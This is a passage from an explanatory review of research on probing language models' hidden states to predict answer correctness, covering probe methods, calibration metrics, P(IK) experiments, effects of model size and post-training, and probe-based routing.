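# Probing language models' internal uncertainty and self-knowledge across model sizes

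## What it means for a language model to know what it knows

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. The usual word for a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact is *hallucination*. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, either in its output or in the numbers it computes while producing that output. When such a signal exists, they say that the model knows what it knows, or has self-knowledge. These terms do not imply that the model is conscious.

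In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but the model answered BMW, which makes an engine with the same name. Signs of doubt could appear in three places.

The *answer probability* is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the text of the answer. It was 0.761 for "BMW", 0.012 for "Volvo" and practically zero for "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers also asked the model whether "BMW" was correct and measured the probability of the word "True", known as P(True), which was 0.941. Its output therefore indicated high confidence in "BMW", which was the wrong answer.

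The *hidden state* is a list of numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Gekhman and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states to estimate the chance that an answer is right. It gave "BMW" 0.024 and "Volvo Buses" 0.465, the highest score among the six candidate answers they list.

The *stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%". The researchers left it out for the Volvo question because written scores had performed poorly in early tests. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) shows how uninformative these scores can be. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered twelve factual questions and gave a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. Oliveira counts eight of the twelve as correct, though the automatic scorer rejected one correct answer over a middle initial. On a different set of questions,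 with a scale from 1 to 10, the same model's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well, so the twelve items are weak evidence about Gemini in general.

These three channels require different levels of access. Anyone who can chat with a model can ask for its stated confidence. Reading answer probabilities requires a provider that exposes them, and reading hidden states requires the model's weights, so outside research on hidden states relies on open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The Volvo question is a hand-picked case, and the advantage of the hidden state over the output was about four times as large for Gemma as for a Llama model of similar size.

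### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a vector (a list of typically several thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Every layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Both add to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum:

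h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that the attention and MLP blocks in layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the vector the token started with, and h_ℓ is its hidden state, or *activation*, at layer ℓ. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a question's last token can reflect the whole question but none of the answer. A researcher can read this state before the model starts its answer.

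After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state on the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This makes long answers look improbable, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead, which raises the figure for "BMW" from 0.761 to 0.873. An answer's probability also depends on its wording. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both count as correct, for example, but a model that splits its probability between two phrasings of the same fact gives each a low probability. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, is meant to avoid this problem.

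A model's *parameters* are the numbers that define what its layers do. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. In this field, a model's size means its number of parameters, so a "9B" model has nine billion. Larger models usually also have longer hidden states, so a classifier that reads these states has more numbers to work with.

Language models are usually trained in two stages. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then makes it follow instructions, hold conversations or reason at length, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that people prefer. Training on text prediction rewards a model for giving each possible next token about the right probability, whereas training on human preferences does not. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic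 base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The large ones gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while versions with RLHF looked miscalibrated until the researchers rescaled their outputs. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model therefore mixes the effects of size and post-training.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use about the simplest version there is:

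1. Put a question to the model and save the hidden state on the question's last token.
2. Let the model answer, compare the answer with the known one, and label the saved vector "right" or "wrong".
3. After a few thousand questions, average the "right" vectors, average the "wrong" vectors, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, w, is a direction that points from wrong towards right.
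4. For a new question with hidden state h, subtract the midpoint m between the two averages and measure how far the remainder lies along w.

The formula is score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w = (2, 0) and m = (2, 1). A new question with hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right" side. The 4 doesn't affect the score because the second number has the same average in both groups.

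The researchers repeated this at every second or fourth layer, depending on the model's size, and kept the layer that worked best, usually one between the middle and the end. Fitting a probe to 10,000 saved vectors took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Nearly all the computing time went into running the models to collect the vectors, which took about 160 hours on graphics processors.

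A probe of this kind, which reads the hidden state before there is any answer, is a *question-only probe*. An *answer probe* reads the hidden state once an answer stands in the text, and the Volvo figures came from one of these. Gekhman and colleagues fitted theirs by logistic regression, which learns a weight for every number in the vector plus a constant b and puts the total through an S-shaped function σ:

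p = σ(w · h + b)

A logistic probe's output lies between 0 and 1, so one can read it as a probability, while a difference-of-means score only ranks questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one logistic probe for the model's state before it solves a problem and another for its state afterwards. Non-linear probes did no better in that study.

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when choosing its next word. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that training the model and training the probe are separate steps, connected only by the hidden-state vectors. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

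A probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with being right, such as a famous topic, or it may have memorised its training examples. One check for memorisation is to train the same probe on random labels. If it still does well, it is flexible enough to memorise, and its success on the real labels means little. Linear probes tend to fit random labels less well than non-linear ones, which is a good reason to prefer them. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, since the probe may be too simple for the form in which the model stores it.

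Testing whether a model uses a signal requires changing the signal and observing what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, giving Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that included an option not to answer. They averaged the model's hidden states over 25 questions on which it strongly favoured an answer, and separately over 25 on which it came close to abstaining. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's hidden states on 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

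That is a large effect, but the test is less independent than it seems. The researchers built the vector from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so abstention was likely to change. The result is good evidence that the model acts on an internal confidence signal, but it doesn't show whether the direction that a correctness probe finds is the same signal.

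### Ranking and calibration

Probe outputs, answer probabilities and stated percentages are all numbers attached to an answer, so the same metrics can be used for all three. For example, suppose a model answers six questions, getting three right, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The *probe error* is 1 − AUROC, here 1/9.

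*Calibration* is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. With good calibration, about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are correct. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), we sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For example, suppose we sort the answers to six questions into two bins, split at a score of 0.5. The upper bin has an average score of 0.77 and two right answers out of three, a gap of 0.10. The lower bin has an average score of 0.30 and one right answer out of three, a gap of 0.03. The ECE is 0.07.

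The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It doesn't require bins. For the six questions, it is 0.15. Lower is better, and the figure reflects both ranking and calibration.

Now raise every score by halving its distance to 1, so that 0.9 becomes 0.95, 0.2 becomes 0.6, and so on.

| Scores for the six answers | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
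|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Each raised halfway to 1 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The AUROC is unchanged because the answers are still in the same order. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. But the scores now average 0.77 when half the answers are right, and the Brier score (0.254 before rounding) is slightly worse than that of giving every answer 0.5, as in the last row. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a predictor that gives the average accuracy for every question can look perfectly calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

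ECE also depends on the bins. Grouping the original six scores into three bins of two gives an ECE of 0.13, double the earlier figure. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default. Comparisons of ECE across papers therefore require caution, especially when the score is a token probability, which is not necessarily an estimate of correctness.

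The Brier score has a different weakness that affects comparisons across model sizes. If a model gets a share *a* of its questions right, assigning a confidence of *a* to every answer earns a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.25 for a model with 50% accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90%. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, so their Brier scores can fall even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

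Poor calibration is easier to fix than a bad ranking. Kumaran and colleagues reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to 0.046 by dividing its raw output scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. They had tuned that number on 1,000 separate questions. This method takes little computation, but it needs labelled questions similar to those the model will face later. It cannot fix a bad ranking because rescaling the scores leaves them in the same order.

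### Three meanings of self-knowledge

A language model's "self-knowledge" can mean predicting whether it will answer a question correctly, judging an answer it has already given, or reporting its own internal state. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting performance and introspection as separate abilities. This separation is justified because evidence for one ability is often weak evidence for another.

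Predicting success means estimating, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They contrast it with judging a proposed answer, which in their set-up the model had no way to identify as its own or somebody else's. Whether Volvo Buses made the B58 is a question about the world, regardless of who proposed that answer, while P(IK) is about whether this particular model will answer correctly.

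In practice, self-knowledge can be hard to distinguish from knowledge of question difficulty. As the same researchers concede, a predictor of success may have learned only that some questions are hard for everybody, which is not much knowledge about the model itself. The natural comparison is an *assessor*, a predictor that sees the text of the question but none of the model's activations. If a probe beats a good assessor, the hidden state has probably contributed information that the assessor could not get from the question's wording.

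Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two further conditions for reporting an internal state. The report must depend on *privileged access*, meaning internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone. It must also come from *second-order computation*, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", as well as use them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns the access condition into a simple test. A model with privileged access should describe its own state better than a second model that has read the same text.

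Some apparent successes at self-report don't show that a model has access to its internal states. In one set of experiments, researchers sorted texts into two classes according to a model's hidden states, showed the model labelled examples, and found that it could label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the input vectors alone, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the model. They then tied the labels to an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to what the texts meant, and the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The model had most likely been using a pattern in the texts. This does not prove that models cannot introspect, but it does mean that a correct self-report can come from the input alone.

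Stated confidence is hard to place among these meanings. "I am 80% sure" reads like a report on an inner state, but a model could arrive at a reasonable number from the type of question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found signs that Gemma 3 27B does more than this. The number drew on information already present just after the answer, before the model had any need for a rating, and token probabilities explained only part of it. They take this as evidence of genuine self-evaluation, though whether it amounts to second-order computation in the strict sense remains open. That question does not affect AUROC or ECE, which measure how stated confidence relates to correctness, regardless of how the model produced it.

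### The question of size

As models grow, their hidden states and their stated confidence may become more informative at different rates. If hidden states improve faster, stated confidence becomes a poorer guide to what a probe could find, and people with access to the weights gain an advantage over everyone else. If stated confidence catches up, most users can find out how certain a model is by asking it.

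There is reason to expect the hidden state to be at least as informative as the model's outputs. In their abstention study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that answer probability and stated confidence each captured only part of what they could decode from the hidden state. There is also direct evidence that probes improve with model size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes on 20 base models from five families and found that, given enough labels, probe error falls as a power law in model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the remaining error by the same fraction. The fit was regular enough to predict a larger model's error from smaller models. But those probes detected safety-related properties of text rather than whether the model's own answer is correct, and a law for base models may not hold after post-training.

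Whether stated confidence or a probe improves faster with model size can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AUROC of stated confidence rises from 0.60 in a small model to 0.70 in a large one, while the AUROC of a probe rises from 0.85 to 0.90. Stated confidence gains twice as many points. But the probe improves more relative to the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC of 1, which shrinks by a third for the probe (from 0.15 to 0.10) and by a quarter for stated confidence (from 0.40 to 0.30).

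## Predicting from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly

Early evidence on model size comes from the P(IK) experiments that Kadavath and colleagues ran in 2022. They trained four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, to estimate from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly.

### P(IK)

To make the labels, the researchers had each model answer every question 30 times at temperature 1, which means sampling each token according to the model's own probabilities. They treated the share of correct answers as the true P(IK) for that question. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". A classifier does best on those copies by predicting 0.67.

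This definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time. Most trivia questions have too many possible wrong answers for luck to matter much.

The classifier was a small extra output layer that read the question's last token. The researchers also tried having the models state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments. They trained the extra layer together with the whole model, which could change the hidden states to make success easier to predict, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. The results show that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the original model already held the prediction.

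For the main tests, the researchers trained the classifier on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, then tested it on other tasks. The table gives the AUROC and then the Brier score for the 52B model.

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
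| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate. Training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by almost four-fifths but raised the AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.987. The trivia classifier was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every passage a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model failed most of those problems, so a low prediction was usually right.

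Both ranking and calibration tended to improve with size. On trivia, the smallest models had the largest calibration errors, and the larger ones were very well calibrated. The trivia classifiers' AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python also generally rose with size. But the researchers retrained each model in full, and larger models learn better, so part of the trend may come from their learning more about which questions are hard. In a test across two models, only a small part of the signal was specific to each.

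P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added context. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" the 52B model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Hints for maths problems also raised the score, and hints that revealed more of the solution raised it more. Misleading hints raised it less, and hints for a different problem lowered it. These results show that the classifier had learned more than which topics are hard, though a classifier with access to the whole prompt could also be detecting that the answer is there.

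### A direction that predicts correctness

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal in open models without retraining them, using the difference-of-means direction described earlier. Each model saw three example questions and then gave one answer, generated with the most probable token at each step, so each question had a single label of right or wrong.

The researchers chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this. They fitted and tested the direction at each layer with three-fold cross-validation. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They then fitted the direction on other TriviaQA questions and applied it, unchanged, to five datasets on different subjects: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, Olympic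 gold medals, simple arithmetic and GSM8K.

For comparison, they trained an assessor for each model on the same trivia questions and labels. A separate OpenAI model turned each question into a list of 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to predict whether the model being assessed would answer correctly. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC, then the assessor's.

| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
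|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
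| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor is slightly better than the probe for every model except Llama 70B. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, beats the probe for all six models, by 3 to 11 points. So when the test questions resemble the training questions, their text alone can predict success better than this simple probe.

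The assessor did much worse on other subjects. It had probably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, which is little help with arithmetic. For five of the six models, it tended to rank arithmetic questions the model got wrong above those it got right, while the probe scored between 0.78 and 0.86. The probe's lead was smaller on birth years and cities. On Olympic medals it was slight for most models, and for Qwen the probe did worse than the assessor. These results are good evidence that hidden states contain information about the chance of success that transfers between subjects better than the assessor's cues.

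Even if a probe beats one text-based assessor, a different assessor might transfer better. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to write conclusions from sets of premises. When correctness was predicted before the model answered, a baseline with four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe under transfer. In reasoning tasks like these, much of the difficulty is visible in the structure of the problem.

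As with P(IK), the ranking transferred better than the scores. For Llama 70B on arithmetic, the direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.84, but a cut-off chosen on trivia predicted whether the model would answer correctly with only 52% accuracy. A direction and cut-off learned from arithmetic questions reached 94%. Using such a probe on a new subject therefore requires some labelled questions from that subject to set the cut-off.

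The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, but the trivia direction's good results on simple arithmetic are evidence against so broad a claim. GSM8K problems need several steps, and the prompt asked for the final number without any written working, so the models got only 11% to 44% of them right. The hidden states still contained some information about correctness, since classifiers trained on GSM8K itself reached an accuracy of 65% to 67%, while those trained on trivia stayed at 50%.

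Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt had asked for an answer in a set format, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. The questions that drew them fell at the low end of the direction, below questions the model tried to answer but got wrong. This suggests that the direction tracks something like confidence, which also affects whether the model attempts an answer.

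A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Among Mistral 7B's birth-year answers, the highest-scoring correct ones were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, where the model gave 1892 instead of 1882. It plausibly had relevant knowledge and got one digit wrong, and a question-only probe can't detect a slip that occurs in the answer.

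The researchers report that the signal is strongest and most consistent in their largest model, but the evidence is thin. Llama 70B had a higher AUROC than Llama 8B on three datasets and a lower one on three. The 70B model is post-trained and the 8B is a base model, so even the gains may not be due to size. On the cities dataset, Mistral 7B's AUROC was as high as Llama 70B's.

Model size had a more consistent effect on the number of labels needed. Across the models, 160 labelled questions were enough to find a fairly good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Larger models needed fewer examples. The researchers attribute this to the two classes becoming more distinct as models grow, which is plausible, but they tested only one model at 70B and one at 32B.

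### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Probes trained on mathematics are much better at predicting success in mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports results from linear probes trained on the hidden state at one of the formatting tokens that separate a question from its answer. The models could write out their working, unlike in the GSM8K test above. For the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the AUROC was 0.85 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.77 on GSM8K. A probe trained on MATH still scored 0.72 on GSM8K. Transfer was similar for most of the other models, but only 0.52 for a DeepSeek reasoning model.

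Other studies also found that much of the outcome is predictable early. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that a classifier can use hidden states to predict whether step-by-step reasoning will succeed before the model writes any tokens. In some cases, letting the classifier also read intermediate steps did not improve the prediction. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) found that eventual correctness is highly predictable after only a few tokens of reasoning.

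These probes might simply detect how hard a problem is for anyone. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues used problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Each problem has a human difficulty score based on students' results. The researchers also measured each model's success rate on each problem by sampling several answers. They trained one probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's success rate. They scored both by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

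| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Word frequencies in the question | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.47 |

Human difficulty was easier to predict from the hidden states than the model's own success was, but it was also easier to predict from the words of the question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the probe for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the true human difficulty scores did. The hidden state therefore contains information beyond what students find hard. The researchers did not compare each probe with other models' success rates, so this information could still reflect what language models in general find hard.

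The distinction matters for size. In an earlier study of 60 models, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found that human difficulty becomes easier to read as models grow. On AMC problems the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.89. They fitted a power law to the gap between the correlation ρ and a perfect score:

1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC problems, so a tenfold increase in size closes about 10% of the remaining gap. For Codeforces programming problems, which also have human difficulty scores, α was 0.066, or about 14% per tenfold increase. On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from other language models' results, α was only 0.020, or less than 5%, and size explained little of the variation. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets contain different problems, but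 it raises the possibility that question-only predictors improve with size partly because larger models have a better sense of general difficulty.

In the 2026 study, post-training affected AUROC more than model size did. On MATH, AUROC was nearly the same for Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5B and 7B, about 0.84 and 0.85. Among 7B models of the same family, it was 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the instruction-following version and 0.74 for a version trained to reason at length.

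Longer reasoning also seems to make success harder to predict. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the majority vote of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be right at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The average AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and the difficult AIME 2025 competition exam fell from 0.78 at low to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The results for the individual benchmarks are less uniform.

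| Test set | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At the high setting the model solved 28 of the 30 problems, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked just two failures. A non-linear probe appeared to recover part of the loss, with an average of 0.76, but this gain also came from AIME, and the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K. The fall on AMC is much better evidence of a decline because it rests on nearly 3,000 problems, although there was no such fall on MATH. A likely reason for the decline is that with more reasoning the outcome depends more on what happens along the way, which a probe cannot fully predict from the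 hidden state at the end of the question.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a model succeeded if at least one of its five attempts worked. The probes scored about 0.9 for two small Qwen coding models and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS. A predictor using only word frequencies scored around 0.85 for the coding models and slightly beat the probe for the DeepSeek model. The hidden state added less to prediction than in mathematics.

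One use for these predictions is *routing*, or choosing which model answers each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router picks the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the probe's estimate that the model will succeed, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. It chose among GPT-OSS at its three settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek reasoning model. On MATH, the router got 92.1% of the problems right for about $12.60, roughly 70% less than the $40 spent using GPT-OSS at the high setting for everything, which got 92.0% right.

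That comparison overstates the benefit of the probes. Using the medium setting for every question cost about $11.80 and gave 91.4% accuracy, so most of the saving was available without routing. On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was also slightly cheaper. The case for routing is stronger on AIME 2025, where the router matched the best model's 93.3% at a 37% lower cost and the medium setting scored only 83.3%, though the test has just 30 questions. Better probes could improve routing, since a router that perfectly predicted which models would answer correctly would have scored 95.7% on MATH at about half the probe router's cost.

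### One answer or the expected success rate

A model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish two targets for a confidence score. *Response calibration* compares the score with whether one answer is right. *Capability calibration* compares it with μ, the model's expected success rate over unlimited attempts at the question. Kadavath and colleagues' true P(IK) estimated μ from 30 attempts, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the result of one answer.

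Suppose a predictor gives a question a score of s before the model answers, and let C be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Then:

average of (s − C)² over many answers = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the expected Brier score for single answers. On the right, (s − μ)² is the squared error in estimating the model's capability, and μ(1 − μ) is the variance from sampling. If μ = 0.7, a perfect estimate still has an expected Brier score of 0.21, all of it from sampling. No question-only predictor can remove the sampling variance, because the question doesn't determine which answer the model will sample.

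This affects comparisons between models. If a larger model answers more consistently, so that μ is close to 0 or 1 on most questions, its Brier score for single answers will improve even if the predictor estimates μ no more accurately. Scoring predictions against μ avoids this problem, though high accuracy can still make the Brier score misleadingly good.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that a probe's Brier score for predicting the success rate on maths problems improved from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. The probe used hidden states from before and after the model asked a clarifying question, so it did not strictly predict from the question alone. Without the models' accuracies, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better prediction.

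When a model gets several attempts, its expected success rate μ is a more useful target than whether a single answer is correct. The chance of at least one right answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, so a model with μ = 0.3 on a question has a 76% chance of answering it correctly at least once in four attempts. A forecast based only on one wrong answer would put that chance at zero. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with Olmo-3-7B, an open model. As the number of attempts grew from 1 to 64, the mean squared error of forecasts based on the true result of one answer rose from 0.035 to 0.080. The error of forecasts from a linear probe fell from 0.037 to 0.015, even though the probe used only the question.

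They also measured how well probes estimate μ on seven sets of questions, using 100 sampled answers per question as the reference. The probes had the lowest Brier scores on all seven sets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B, and they used less compute than generating one token. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence did at least as well as the probe on every set, though in some cases only after recalibration on labelled questions.

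The researchers' minimum standard was a predictor that picks its confidence at random between 0 and 1, and the probes beat it in every case. Always predicting 0.5 is a harder baseline to beat because its Brier score is exactly 1/12 lower, and lower is better. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the random predictor scores 0.211 for Qwen3-8B, so always predicting 0.5 would score 0.128, which is better than the probe's 0.157.

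## Judging an answer after the model has given it

An answer probe reads the hidden state after the model has answered, so it may detect mistakes that a question-only probe can't predict, such as a wrong digit in A. A. Milne's birth year. Its training examples are question-answer pairs labelled right or wrong. Researchers must also choose which token to read, because an answer may contain many tokens and the ones just after it could be used too.

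### Which token to read

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, fed a model simple true and false statements on six topics, including cities and animals, and trained a small neural network on the hidden states at the last token. This network was a *truth probe*, which tells true statements from false ones regardless of who wrote them. According to a literature review by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the probe was 60% to 80% accurate, worked across topics, and beat methods based on prompting or output probabilities.

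Probes' advantage over prompting is hard to see in at least one newer model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of statements. Linear probes, non-linear probes, and P(True) with six examples in the prompt all had AUROCs of at least 0.96.

The last token can be a poor place to probe when an answer runs on. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", the mistake is "Sydney", but by "coast" the hidden state may mostly reflect geography. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, here "Sydney". They also reported that a model's hidden states could encode the right answer to a question the model consistently got wrong. Later work has largely accepted the first finding and tested the second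 much more strictly.

When a model reasons at length, a verifier can do worse if it reads more tokens. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a small network to rank several solutions to the same maths problem from the hidden states at the end of each step. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, a network that read only the final answer had an AUROC of 0.884, while one that also read the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.672. This is probably because the model tries ideas during its reasoning that it later drops, so the hidden state at such a step reflects a mistake that isn't in the final answer.

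### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* study, the source of the Volvo question, turned Orgad and colleagues' second claim into something measurable. It defines knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For one question, take every pair made of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and let a scoring function rate both:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

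If K equals 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that scoring function. The complete definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, but the researchers used one phrasing to save computation. K resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't score well just by recognising which questions are easy.

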